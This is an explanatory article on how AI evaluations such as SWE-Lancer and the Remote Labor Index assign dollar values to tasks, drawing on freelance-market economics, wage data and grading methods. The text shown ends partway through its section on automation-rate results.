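# Pricing AI test tasks by freelance payouts and professional wages

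## What it means to put a price on a test task

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. A task can be a multiple-choice question, a bug in a computer program or a request for a finished report. Evaluators run the system on each task, often more than once, and grade the results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an intergovernmental network on AI measurement, calls a single problem a "test item" and a single attempt at it a "trial". It notes that others often say "benchmark" where it says "evaluation".

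Most evaluations report the share of tasks a system passed. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 also attach a dollar figure to each task. SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index use what clients paid freelancers, while GDPval multiplies the hours an expert needs by the wage for that expert's occupation. An evaluation's price anchor is the rule it uses to assign a dollar figure to each task.

### Why evaluators use dollars

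A pass rate counts every task equally. Correcting a line of text on a web page raises it as much as rebuilding a payment system, even though the second is much more work. A dollar value gives each task a size, and an evaluator can add these values up. Dollars are also familiar. Someone who has never seen the tasks has a rough idea of how much work $50 buys, but probably doesn't know what 62 points on an unfamiliar test means.

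Dollar figures also let readers compare the cost of human and AI work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while AI agents running on two models of the time cost $0.94 and $2.39. The agents save money only when their work is good enough to use. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records economic figures for each of its 100 office tasks partly to allow this cost comparison. It also weights the tasks by these figures, so a system gets more credit for a task with a higher price.

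The NAAIMES guide tells evaluators to decide in advance what they are trying to measure, which it calls the "measurement construct". A dollar figure makes this step easy to skip, because the price of a job, the cost of doing it and the benefit of having it done are all measured in dollars.

### Two price anchors and a time anchor

The payout is the sum a client actually paid a worker for a finished job. Writing V for the dollar value of a task and P for the payout, the rule is

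V = P.

The evaluator looks up the payout in a record of a real transaction, so this method works only for jobs that somebody paid for. A payout differs from a posted budget, which is the amount a client offers when advertising the job.

A wage-imputed value needs no transaction. The evaluator estimates how many hours, h, a skilled person would take, chooses an hourly rate, w, as the reference wage, and multiplies:

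V = h × w.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI output with the energy it takes to produce, uses this formula with the occupation's median hourly wage. Some evaluators add a factor for what an employer pays on top of wages. *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies by 1.3 for the United States and 1.45 for China and calls the result "human replacement cost". A language model first estimates the hours for *AlphaEval*, and experts in the field then adjust them.

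A time anchor gives the size of a task in hours, h, without putting a price on it. The research non-profit METR used this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which rates an AI system by its time horizon, the length in human working time of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the general method "capability anchoring", which means expressing an AI system's ability on an outside scale that people already understand. Measuring the hours for each task takes work. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each of the 228 METR tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, and METR combined the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.

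Dividing a task's payout P by the hours h it takes gives the implied hourly rate, r = P / h. For a whole task set, the rate is total dollars divided by total hours. A value imputed from a reference wage w equals the payout only when w equals r, and there is no general reason why it should. The office tasks of Zhou and colleagues take 2.32 hours on average and have an average price of $6.86, converted from yuan, which implies a rate of about $3 an hour. Those prices are partly quotations from office workers and partly expert estimates. An evaluator who multiplied the same hours by an American wage would get a total many times larger.

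### One repair and its many figures

An invented example shows how much the figures for one task can differ. The checkout page of a small online shop stops accepting orders from phones. The owner advertises the repair at $150 as a fixed-price job, meaning the client pays one sum for an agreed result, however long it takes. A freelance web developer replies that the fault is probably more complicated than the advertisement suggests, and they agree on $200. She finishes in 4 hours. Another client had offered her $40 an hour for the same afternoon. The shop loses $2,000 in profit for every day the page stays broken. One in four freelancers with her experience would have failed to fix it, and an AI system would fail on six attempts in ten.

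The wage-imputed value requires a wage from outside the story. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the US median hourly wage in May 2025 as $44.54 for web developers and $24.51 for all occupations.

| Quantity | How it arises | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Posted budget | The owner's first offer | $150 |
| Payout | The sum the owner paid | $200 |
| Cost to the worker | 4 hours at the $40 she turned down | $160 |
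| Hours of effort | Her working time | 4 hours |
| Wage-imputed value, web developers | 4 × $44.54 | $178 |
| Wage-imputed value, all occupations | 4 × $24.51 | $98 |
| Wage-imputed value with a factor for benefits | 4 × $44.54 × 1.3 | $232 |
| Chance of failure | Failed attempts out of all attempts | 25% for freelancers, 60% for the AI system |
| Value to the buyer | Profit the shop no longer loses | $2,000 a day |

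These rows reflect the price paid, the cost to the worker, the hours of effort, the chance of failure and the value to the buyer. Each depends on different circumstances.

The developer would not have taken less than $160, and the owner would have paid well over $200 rather than leave the page broken for another day. Any price in between would have left both of them better off. The price they agreed on depended on how many other freelancers answered, how urgent the owner sounded and how well the two bargained. An evaluation that recorded the posted budget of $150 would price the job at less than the developer would have accepted.

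**The cost to the worker** is what she gave up by taking the job, which depends on her situation as well as the task. A student with an empty afternoon might give up almost nothing. An employer's cost also includes insurance, leave and other benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that civilian workers averaged $33.85 an hour in wages and $15.61 in benefits in June 2026, so benefits added 46% to wages. The wage survey behind the $44.54 median leaves out both benefit costs and the self-employed. The median therefore describes developers on a payroll, while the person who fixed the page is a freelancer who covers her own insurance and idle days out of what clients pay her.

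This developer took four hours, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that highly skilled people can finish tasks far faster than average employees. If a specialist in checkout software had found the fault in an hour and a half, the fixed payout would still be $200, so the implied hourly rate would rise from $50 to $133. The wage-imputed value would fall from $178 to $67, even though the shop would have received the same repair.

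In an evaluation, a task's difficulty is the **chance of failure** for a given worker or AI system. It is not naturally measured in money or time. Copying product descriptions into the shop's catalogue for four hours takes as long as the repair, but hardly anyone would fail at it. If the checkout page had broken on the eve of a holiday sale, the owner might have paid $400, but the fault would have been no harder to find.

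Measurements on AI systems confirm that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to whether AI will fail at it, though how good a guide it is depends on the kind of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI responses to more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. On average, 60% of responses were acceptable, and the rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times longer. Human time predicts failure much better on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were scarcely harder for AI systems than shorter ones. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a task with twice the hours, or twice the wage-imputed value, is twice as hard.

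**The value to the buyer.** The repair is worth $2,000 to the shop if the next available freelancer could have finished it a day later, and $6,000 if it would have taken three days longer. The payout shows only that the owner's willingness to pay, the most they would give for the result, is at least that amount. A hobby club with the same fault on its website might not pay even $50. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, therefore warns against equating pay or working hours directly with economic value. It treats a score that weights tasks by price as still a measure of performance.

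The distinction has practical consequences, because a buyer choosing between a person and an AI system needs several of the quantities at once. *UpBench* (2025) models the choice between AI, human and mixed work with the probability of success, the cost and the value of a successful outcome as separate terms. A simple version for the shop takes the probability of success, p, the value of a working page, B, and the cost of the attempt, c, and compares

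p × B − c.

Suppose that an AI attempt costs $2, that the owner pays the freelancer whether or not she succeeds, and that a failed attempt does no further damage. With $2,000 at stake, hiring the freelancer is worth 0.75 × $2,000 − $200 = $1,300 on average and using the AI system is worth 0.40 × $2,000 − $2 = $798, so the owner should hire the freelancer. If a broken page cost the shop only $400, hiring the freelancer would be worth $100 and using the AI system $158, so the owner should try the AI system. The two options are worth the same when about $566 is at stake. The payout, the hours and both failure rates are the same throughout, so the owner also needs to know the value of the repair to choose between them.

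An evaluator who adds this repair to a task set has to give it a single price, and nearly every dollar amount in the table is a plausible choice. The $200 payout may partly reflect how freelancers and clients find each other and bargain, not only the work itself. Using hours and a wage instead requires deciding whose hours and whose wage to count. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* shows a tenth of US web developers earning $23.12 an hour or less and another tenth earning $78.03 or more, which would price the same four hours anywhere from about $92 to $312. Another question is whether AI systems fail more often at $200 jobs than at $50 jobs. The shop owner knew only that phone orders had stopped, and the developer had to ask questions before she could agree a price, so a version with a complete description and an automatic test may no longer be the job that cost $200. If a system passes that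 version and the evaluation credits it with $200, it is also unclear who, if anyone, is $200 better off.

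## How prices are set for freelance work

Upwork is an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. It was called oDesk before it merged with a competitor in 2014 and later changed its name. Economists have studied pay on oDesk and similar platforms closely, because the platforms keep records of applications and bids and have sometimes let researchers run experiments on real jobs. Most of these data come from 2008 to 2014, so the dollar amounts are old, but Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, report that many core features of the large platform they studied stayed largely the same between 2008 and 2023.

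### From the job post to the review

A client starts by writing a job post with a title, a description, a category and a list of required skills, and chooses whether to pay by the hour or a fixed price. On the platform described in *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?* (Barach and Horton, 2020), clients also had to say whether they preferred low rates, a mix of experience and value, or the most experienced workers at higher rates, and applicants could see the answer. The first recorded price appears at this step, as a posted budget for a fixed-price job and usually as a range of hourly rates for an hourly job. A client who attracts nobody suitable can raise the offer, as sponsors of unsolved software issues sometimes do with their bounties.

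Freelancers then apply, each naming a price. In Barach and Horton's data, an average opening drew 35 applications, of which the employer opened about seven and replied to about two. Stanton and Thomas found that clients who hired someone chose from the cheapest tenth of bids only slightly more than 10% of the time, about as often as if they had ignored price.

Most hired freelancers get the price they asked for. About 11% of the hired workers in Barach and Horton's control group accepted less after bargaining. Employers filled only about 40% of openings within six months, so most posted offers did not lead to a payout in that time.

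The work can change after hiring. *Landing The First Job* (Stanton and Thomas, 2014) explains that either side could renegotiate or cancel an oDesk job at any time. Suppose the developer repairing the checkout page had found that the shop's payment software was also out of date. In an hourly job she would have been paid for the extra hours, but in a fixed-price job she would have had to ask for more money or do the extra work for nothing.

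For hourly jobs, the platform's software logs the hours, and the platform guarantees that the client pays for them. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, notes that for fixed-price jobs in 2010, oDesk did not record hours and let employers pay whatever they chose. Workers' profiles still showed the price originally agreed, so prices collected from profiles could differ from what clients paid.

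The platform takes its fee out of the payment. oDesk kept 10%, and *Experience Markets* (Stanton and Thomas, 2018) reports that the average fee later rose. Client and worker then rate each other from one to five. These ratings tend to be generous. Before Pallais's experiment, 83% of low-wage data-entry workers averaged at least four. A worker could erase a rating only by refunding the pay.

The table shows these steps for the $200 checkout repair, assuming the developer first asked for $220 and the platform charged 10%.

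| Step | Price on record | Checkout repair |
|---|---|---|
| Job post | Posted budget | $150 |
| Application | The developer's bid | $220 |
| Hiring | Agreed price | $200 |
| Payment | Payout | $200 |
| Platform fee | What the developer receives | $180 |

### Reputation, location and competition

A newcomer with no ratings has trouble finding work at any price. To measure how much a first rating helps, Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, and 3,767 people applied asking for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random, rated their work and compared their later careers with those of the rest. Among workers who had never had a job on the platform, 30% of those with an ordinary rating from her found work in the next two months, compared with 12% of those she had not hired. The rated workers earned $27 on average, compared with $10 for the others, and advertised an hourly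 rate about 10% higher.

The workers had probably not become much better at data entry, since they worked 7.6 hours on average and received no training. They were no more likely than the control group to find other jobs while other employers could see that Pallais had hired them but not how she had rated them. The difference appeared in the week after the ratings became public. Pallais also gave some workers a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality. Among workers who already had experience on oDesk, an ordinary rating made no significant difference, but those in the group eligible for detailed comments advertised rates about 15% higher than those who got ordinary ratings. These percentages are based on the rates that some of the cheapest workers on the platform asked for, so the discount a new programmer accepts could be quite different.

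Newcomers can also rely on an agency's reputation. Small agencies on oDesk vouched for their members in return for a share of their earnings. Stanton and Thomas found that newcomers in an agency earned about 20% more per hour in their first jobs than similar newcomers working alone. Agencies pick good workers, so some of this gap could reflect ability that the researchers couldn't see. But when freelancers already on the platform joined an agency, they asked for higher wages as soon as the agency's name appeared on their profiles. Good feedback later raised the wages of independent workers by 10% and those of agency members by only 3%, since clients already had some reason to trust the members.

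Where freelancers live affects the price because it affects what else they could earn. In the records Stanton and Thomas analysed for their 2025 paper, 89% of transactions crossed a border, and the worker was usually in the country with lower wages. Exchange rates also matter because bids are in US dollars. Of the workers they surveyed in countries that don't use the dollar, 82% said its value against their own currency affected their bids. When the rupee weakens, a dollar buys more in India, so a programmer there can afford to bid fewer dollars for the same repair.

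Freelancers also add a margin to the cost of their time. Let c be the lowest hourly wage a worker would accept for a job, w the wage they ask for and q(w) the chance that the client hires them at that wage. Ignoring fees, the expected gain from each hour of the job is

(w − c) × q(w).

A higher bid raises the first factor and lowers the second, so the worker can charge a larger margin when clients are less sensitive to price. Stanton and Thomas could not observe c, so they inferred it from how strongly hiring responded to bids in 170,556 hourly jobs from 2008 to 2010. Clients may pay more for better workers, which would hide their sensitivity to price. The researchers therefore used changes in bids that were largely unrelated to a worker's quality, such as those caused by exchange rates and by the number of people applying for similar jobs.

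The average bid was $11.43 an hour, including the platform's 10% fee, and the average margin was 28% of the worker's cost. The margin estimate depends on the assumption that workers bid in their own best interest. It seems about right, since a 2023 survey of 113 freelancers gave margins between 23% and 38%, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Competition reduces the margin only slightly. The same worker bid about 3.6% less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten. The average client considered 18 applicants, mostly early ones, and saw real differences between them.

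A client's hiring history also affects the price. Employers with no hires on their profile received hourly bids more than 7% higher than employers with several, according to *Experience Markets*. Stanton and Thomas attribute almost all of the difference to larger freelancer margins, because new employers respond less to price. The difference does not appear to be a charge for beginners being harder to work for, since experienced employers with poor ratings received lower bids than those with good ratings. A shop owner hiring a freelancer for the first time may therefore pay more than a regular client for the same repair.

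### Buyers' power, past pay and round numbers

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small tasks, the buyer sets the price and workers decide whether to accept it. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) estimated how many workers a buyer loses by paying less. The researchers used records of more than 640,000 batches of tasks to see how quickly workers completed them. A direct comparison was inconclusive because tasks with higher pay also differ in length and appeal. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict each batch's pay from its description and settings, and another to predict how long it would stay open. They then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also closed sooner than predicted. Pay that was 10% higher shortened the time a batch stayed open by only about 0.8%. They also reanalysed five experiments that had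 varied pay at random and found similarly small effects.

Both methods put the elasticity of labour supply at around 0.1, meaning that a buyer who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of the workers. In the simplest textbook model, a buyer facing an elasticity of η makes the most profit by paying

η / (1 + η)

of what the work is worth to them. With η = 0.1 this is about 9%. Real buyers need not push pay that low, but the model shows how far a price could fall below the value of the work. Freelancers on a platform like Upwork are in a stronger position because they propose their own prices. In the market that Stanton and Thomas studied, workers kept about 46% of the combined gain from a hire. The Mechanical Turk result is therefore more relevant to tests built from very small tasks than to a $200 repair.

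Seeing a freelancer's past pay also affects what a client pays. In an experiment in late 2014, the platform hid applicants' past hourly wages from 2,974 employers and left them visible to 2,948 others. Barach and Horton report that the employers who could not see past wages looked at about 7% more applicants and asked more questions. They filled 43% of their openings, compared with 40% for the other group. The people they hired had earned 13% less in the past, and they paid an average of $10.93 an hour instead of $12.29, or 11% less.

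The platform had divided the employers at random, so the jobs in the two groups should have been similar on average. Hiding workers' past pay from employers lowered the price of similar work by a tenth, mainly because employers hired people who charged less. There was no sign that the work was worse, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule that out. Hiding past pay may also have helped workers who bargained. They ended up with 96% of their original bid, compared with 88% when employers could see their past pay, but this evidence is weak because there were only 105 jobs on each side.

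Urgency probably raises prices too, although its effect is harder to measure. Stanton and Thomas estimate that considering one more applicant costs a client about $1.21, and they suggest that some of this is the cost of delay. A client in a hurry has reason to consider fewer applicants, so each one faces fewer rivals.

Some prices are just round numbers. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that wages cluster at round numbers in payroll data and in online labour markets. Wages were missing both just above and just below the round numbers, which suggests that employers were rounding. If the clusters arose because workers saw $10.00 as much better than $9.99, wages would be missing only just below $10, because employers would raise them to $10. The study is about wages, but a client who posts a $150 budget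 for a repair of unknown length probably hasn't calculated it any more precisely.

### Fixed prices and hourly rates

Whether a job has a fixed price or an hourly rate depends partly on how well the client can describe it in advance. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) develops a theory of this choice based on private construction projects. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps any savings and so has a strong reason to work efficiently, but the buyer has to pay for a detailed design first, and the two sides have to renegotiate if the design turns out to be wrong. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer covers the builder's costs and adds a fee, so the builder has less reason to economise, but changes are easier to make. The theory favours fixed prices for simple projects and cost-plus contracts for complex ones, which are expensive to specify fully and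 more likely to need changes. An earlier version (Bajari and Tadelis, 1999) also favoured cost-plus contracts when finishing sooner is worth more to the buyer.

An hourly freelance job is similar to a cost-plus contract because the client pays for the time it takes. Suppose that paying by the hour would add $60 to a $400 job because the freelancer has less reason to hurry. A fixed price avoids that $60, but the client has to describe the job fully in advance and spend $100 on renegotiation if it changes. For converting a folder of documents to a new format, the description might take $10 of the client's time and the chance of a change might be 10%, so the fixed price adds $20 in expected costs and is cheaper. For a booking app that the client can only vaguely picture, the description might cost $80 and the chance of a change might be 70%. The fixed price then adds $150 in expected costs,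 so paying by the hour is cheaper.

Freelance jobs broadly follow this pattern. Stanton and Thomas found that fixed-price jobs on oDesk tended to have small budgets and involve non-technical work. Hourly jobs made up 70% of jobs on oDesk in 2010, according to Pallais, and the average hired worker in the larger set of hourly jobs from 2008 to 2010 billed about 71 hours. The pattern is only a correlation, and the platforms make hourly work less risky than it would be elsewhere, because clients can monitor the work through the platform's software and stop the job when they like.

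A freelancer who bids a fixed price also has to allow for later changes to the work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates that adapting a highway paving contract after its award costs about 10% of the winning bid on average. Bidders take these costs into account when they set their prices. A freelancer's fixed price may include a similar allowance, although software projects and paving jobs run into different problems. The winning bid can also be too low, since the bidder who most underestimates the work is often the cheapest.

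The experiments on reputation and past pay and the estimates of workers' margins involved hourly jobs. Barach and Horton left out fixed-price jobs because the bidding and hiring work differently. Stanton and Thomas excluded them because they vary in length and complexity in ways the data don't show, but freelancers told them that they also earn more than their costs on fixed-price work. The same factors probably affect fixed-price pay, but the percentages may differ.

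### Rate and scope within a fixed price

A fixed price is the implied hourly rate multiplied by the number of hours. A $600 job could be 10 hours at $60 an hour or 30 hours at $20 an hour. The client and the freelancer may have a good idea which it is, but others can't tell from the price alone.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff at OpenAI and Upwork, compares AI-related job posts on Upwork with all other posts there. A post counted as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. The adjusted figures below compare posts in the same month and the same narrow category of work.

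| | Raw difference, AI-related against other posts | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Posted fixed-price budget | about 70% higher | about 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | about 9% higher | about 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of a hired hourly contract | – | about 41% higher |

Someone who saw only the budgets might conclude that AI-related skills command a premium of about 50%. The hourly jobs suggest otherwise. Clients offered almost the same rate for an hour of AI-related work, but they bought many more hours. If fixed-price jobs differed by the same amounts, their budgets would be higher by a factor of

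1.015 × 1.41 ≈ 1.43,

or 43%, which is most of the 52% gap. Nearly all of that 43% comes from the hours. Chin and colleagues likewise conclude that the larger budgets may reflect larger projects.

This calculation is rough because it applies differences between hourly jobs to fixed-price ones. It also combines the budgets and hourly rates that clients posted with the hours that freelancers logged after being hired. For hourly rates, the researchers used the midpoint of the posted range. Work done after the first 90 days doesn't count.

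AI-related posts listed 3.35 distinct tasks on average, only 5% more than the 3.19 in other posts. Most of the additional hours on AI-related projects must therefore have gone into longer tasks or slower work. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients may be paying for more experimentation and refinement.

The hours a job takes also depend on who does it, as with the specialist who could have fixed the checkout page in an hour and a half. In *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, Horton (2025) studied an experiment that imposed minimum hourly wages on randomly chosen job posts. The minimums were $0, $2, $3 and $4 across 160,000 posts, according to *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. With a minimum wage, fewer employers hired anyone, those who did paid more per hour, and the number of hours worked fell substantially. In a summary of the experiment,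 Horton attributes part of the drop in hours to employers switching to more productive workers, who finished their projects in less time.

An evaluator with the records of an hourly job can see the rate and the hours separately. For fixed-price jobs with no logged hours, the evaluator has to time the work or estimate the hours to find out whether a $760 payout bought more work than a $500 one or just a more expensive freelancer.

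## Tests that use what clients paid

SWE-Lancer takes its prices from jobs that one software company advertised on Upwork. The Remote Labor Index uses finished projects bought from freelancers, who were asked what each project had earned.

### One company's software jobs

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. Its tasks come from Upwork jobs for Expensify, an expense-tracking software company that publishes much of its code. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 tasks worth $1 million in total, while a lay summary of the conference paper, *SWE-Lancer*, gives the number as nearly 1,500. Prices average about $700 and run from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature, which counts for as much money as 640 of the cheapest fixes.

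All the jobs concern one company's software, so the prices reflect how one buyer pays. A first-time client might have paid more for the same fixes.

There are two kinds of tasks. In an engineering task, the AI system gets a description of the problem and a copy of the code, and has to write the fix or feature. End-to-end tests then operate the finished application in a web browser, as a user would. For the shop's broken checkout page, such a test might open the page on a simulated phone, fill a basket and try to pay. Experienced software engineers checked each test three times. The system earns the full price if its work passes and nothing if it fails, even if it solves most of the problem.

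In Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a separate implementation that anyone can run, the system being tested can call a "user tool" while it works. The tool rebuilds the application, starts it and runs a scripted browser session, which takes three or four minutes. The scoring program later repeats the same steps. A freelancer would also try out a fix before handing it in, although clients don't usually supply the script. Reliable tests are hard to write even with careful checking, and Inspect Evals removed three of the 198 engineering tasks in the public part of the dataset after finding problems with them.

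In a managerial task, the system reads several proposals for solving a problem and picks one, as a technical lead would, without writing any code. Its choice counts as correct if it matches that of the manager who originally handled the job. Of the 463 tasks in the public set, 265 are managerial.

### The price of a manager's choice

Every task in Inspect Evals' version has a price, which the documentation defines as the "payment amount for the task". The program calculates a system's earnings by adding up the prices of the tasks the system gets right, including both engineering tasks, where the system writes a fix, and managerial tasks, where it chooses a proposal.

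It is much less clear that anyone was paid that sum for choosing. Miserendino and colleagues call the managers "hired", so somebody presumably paid them. But neither their summary nor the Inspect Evals documentation describes the price of a managerial task as the manager's pay. The tasks come from advertisements for software work, so the price is more likely what the client paid for the fix.

The dollar figure may record a payment for different work from what the system does in the test. Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a repair, and a manager spends half an hour choosing between four proposals. The test would credit a system that makes the same choice with $1,000, which implies a rate of $2,000 an hour for the manager's part of the job. A system that picked at random would be right a quarter of the time and earn $250 on average. Random guessing would earn practically nothing on an engineering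 task, because it would almost never produce a working feature.

At launch, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 8.0% of the engineering tasks in the public set and 37.0% of the managerial tasks. Inspect Evals later ran GPT-4o on some of the tasks, and it solved 1 of 19 engineering tasks and 46 of 100 managerial ones. With samples of that size, the differences from the original results could be due to chance. No model that Miserendino and colleagues tested at launch solved most of the full set.

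Those scores are for models from early 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI revised the dataset so that systems no longer need an internet connection while working on a task, because the connection had been a major source of variation in the results. It published new results with the revised dataset and in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Later scores may be higher partly because the tasks changed. The $1 million total also refers to the original dataset.

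### Buying finished projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI systems, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Scale AI said the Index uses freelance work because such projects are self-contained and come with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable (the finished files the client receives). The Index has 240 projects, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs, music and browser games.

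To find projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 job categories and excluded those that didn't suit a standardised test, such as those that require talking to a client. They posted a job on Upwork for each of the 43 remaining categories. The freelancers they hired supplied samples of work they had already done and confirmed that they had the right to sell it.

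The researchers recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects, paying between $15 and $200 for each, with an average of $41. This payment bought a copy of old work for use in a test, and it doesn't affect the project's dollar value in the Index. The developer who repaired the checkout page for $200 might have sold her files for $41, and the Index would still list the task at $200.

A complete project consists of the brief, the input files the freelancer worked from and the deliverable. The researchers asked for missing material, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and rewrote the briefs in a common format, staying close to the client's wording where they could. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider using real projects an advantage over tests whose tasks experts made up. They also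 point out that a small payment may not give people enough reason to reconstruct a job in full detail.

Not every project came from a past Upwork job. Mazeika and colleagues count 207 projects from their Upwork postings and another 7 from a search for rarer kinds of work, including some pieces they commissioned themselves. For a further 33, they found good examples of digital work online and asked the people who made them for permission, how long the work took and the monetary value of their labour. These counts add up to 247, 7 more than the final set of 240.

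The projects are large for an AI evaluation. They took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60, though a few very big jobs raise both averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. The longest project took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. The projects are worth $143,991 in total.

### Money earned or a fair price

Mazeika and colleagues define a project's cost as either the amount the freelancer earned for it or a "fair price" that the professional estimated for recreating the work from scratch. The amount earned is close to a payout, while the fair price is an opinion about what a payout should be.

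The paper says clients paid for most of the projects, so most of the figures probably come from real sales. The fair prices may be concentrated among the 33 projects from the wider internet, some of which may never have had a client. If the fair prices were limited to that group, they would affect about one project in seven.

Both kinds of figure come from the professionals' own accounts of what they had earned, and the researchers used the midpoint when someone gave a range. Many of the answers are round numbers, but fixed prices are often round too, so a figure of $500 could be exact or a rough memory of $460. The word "earned" is also ambiguous, since the checkout developer could truthfully report her pay either before or after the platform's fee.

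Self-reported figures can also be consistently too high or too low. Brand and Burnham acknowledge this risk for the hours but find it reassuring that projects with more reported hours also tend to have higher reported prices. This is only a partial check, because the same person usually supplied both numbers. A freelancer who remembers a project as bigger than it was could overstate both.

On average, the 358 freelancers recruited had completed 89 jobs on Upwork, worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364, or about $263 a job and $10 an hour. The projects in the Index average $632.60 and about $22 an hour. This rough comparison suggests that the average project in the Index paid better than the jobs these freelancers usually did. It doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, because freelancers may have chosen to sell their most impressive projects, some projects came from people outside this group,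 and the researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they collected.

Other features of the data push the total down. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation, although most of the projects with a known date were up to five years old. If freelance prices had risen by 20% since a $500 job was done, the same work would now cost $600. The cost is also missing for 5% of the projects, so an AI system that completes one of them raises its automation rate but earns no dollars.

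In some projects, the price covers more work than the test requires. The researchers left some features that the freelancer had delivered out of the brief, and told evaluators to ignore those parts of the human work. An AI system can therefore earn the full price by doing less than the freelancer did. This affects a small part of the set, since fewer than 20 projects have special notes of any kind for evaluators.

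### Grading by eye

SWE-Lancer can use automatic tests because they can check whether software behaves as specified. No similar test exists for a logo or an animated advertisement, so the Remote Labor Index uses trained evaluators and subject experts. They read the brief, look through the freelancer's deliverable and then open the AI system's version next to it. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, they allow the AI system similar ones.

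Three evaluators judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI system's work passes. At launch an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because many failures were obvious and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every deliverable failed, so high agreement was likely even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more informative. They re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed. They also regraded one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed.

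Even so, a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best score at launch. The launch results show clearly that AI systems failed at most of the projects, but they show less clearly whether the true success rate was 2% or 5%.

The AI systems succeeded so rarely that the automation rate was also a poor way to tell them apart. The researchers therefore had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and choose the one closer to acceptable. They converted these choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rate chess players, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The best AI system at launch scored 509. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, even when neither had completed many projects.

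Human grading is slow and expensive, so the developers have tried to replace it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes an AI judge that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about as many deliverables from older models as human evaluators had. It then passed 17.9% of the work from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 18.8% of the work from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively.

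One bathroom design shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The brief asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator notices these flaws only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could still help developers see which of two versions is better, but they can't use it to measure how many projects a client would pay for.

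### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The best system in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial AI agent, with an automation rate of 2.5%, equivalent to 6 of the 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 reached 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.8%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One typical failure was an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

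By February 2026 the best score was still only about 4%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The July update reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

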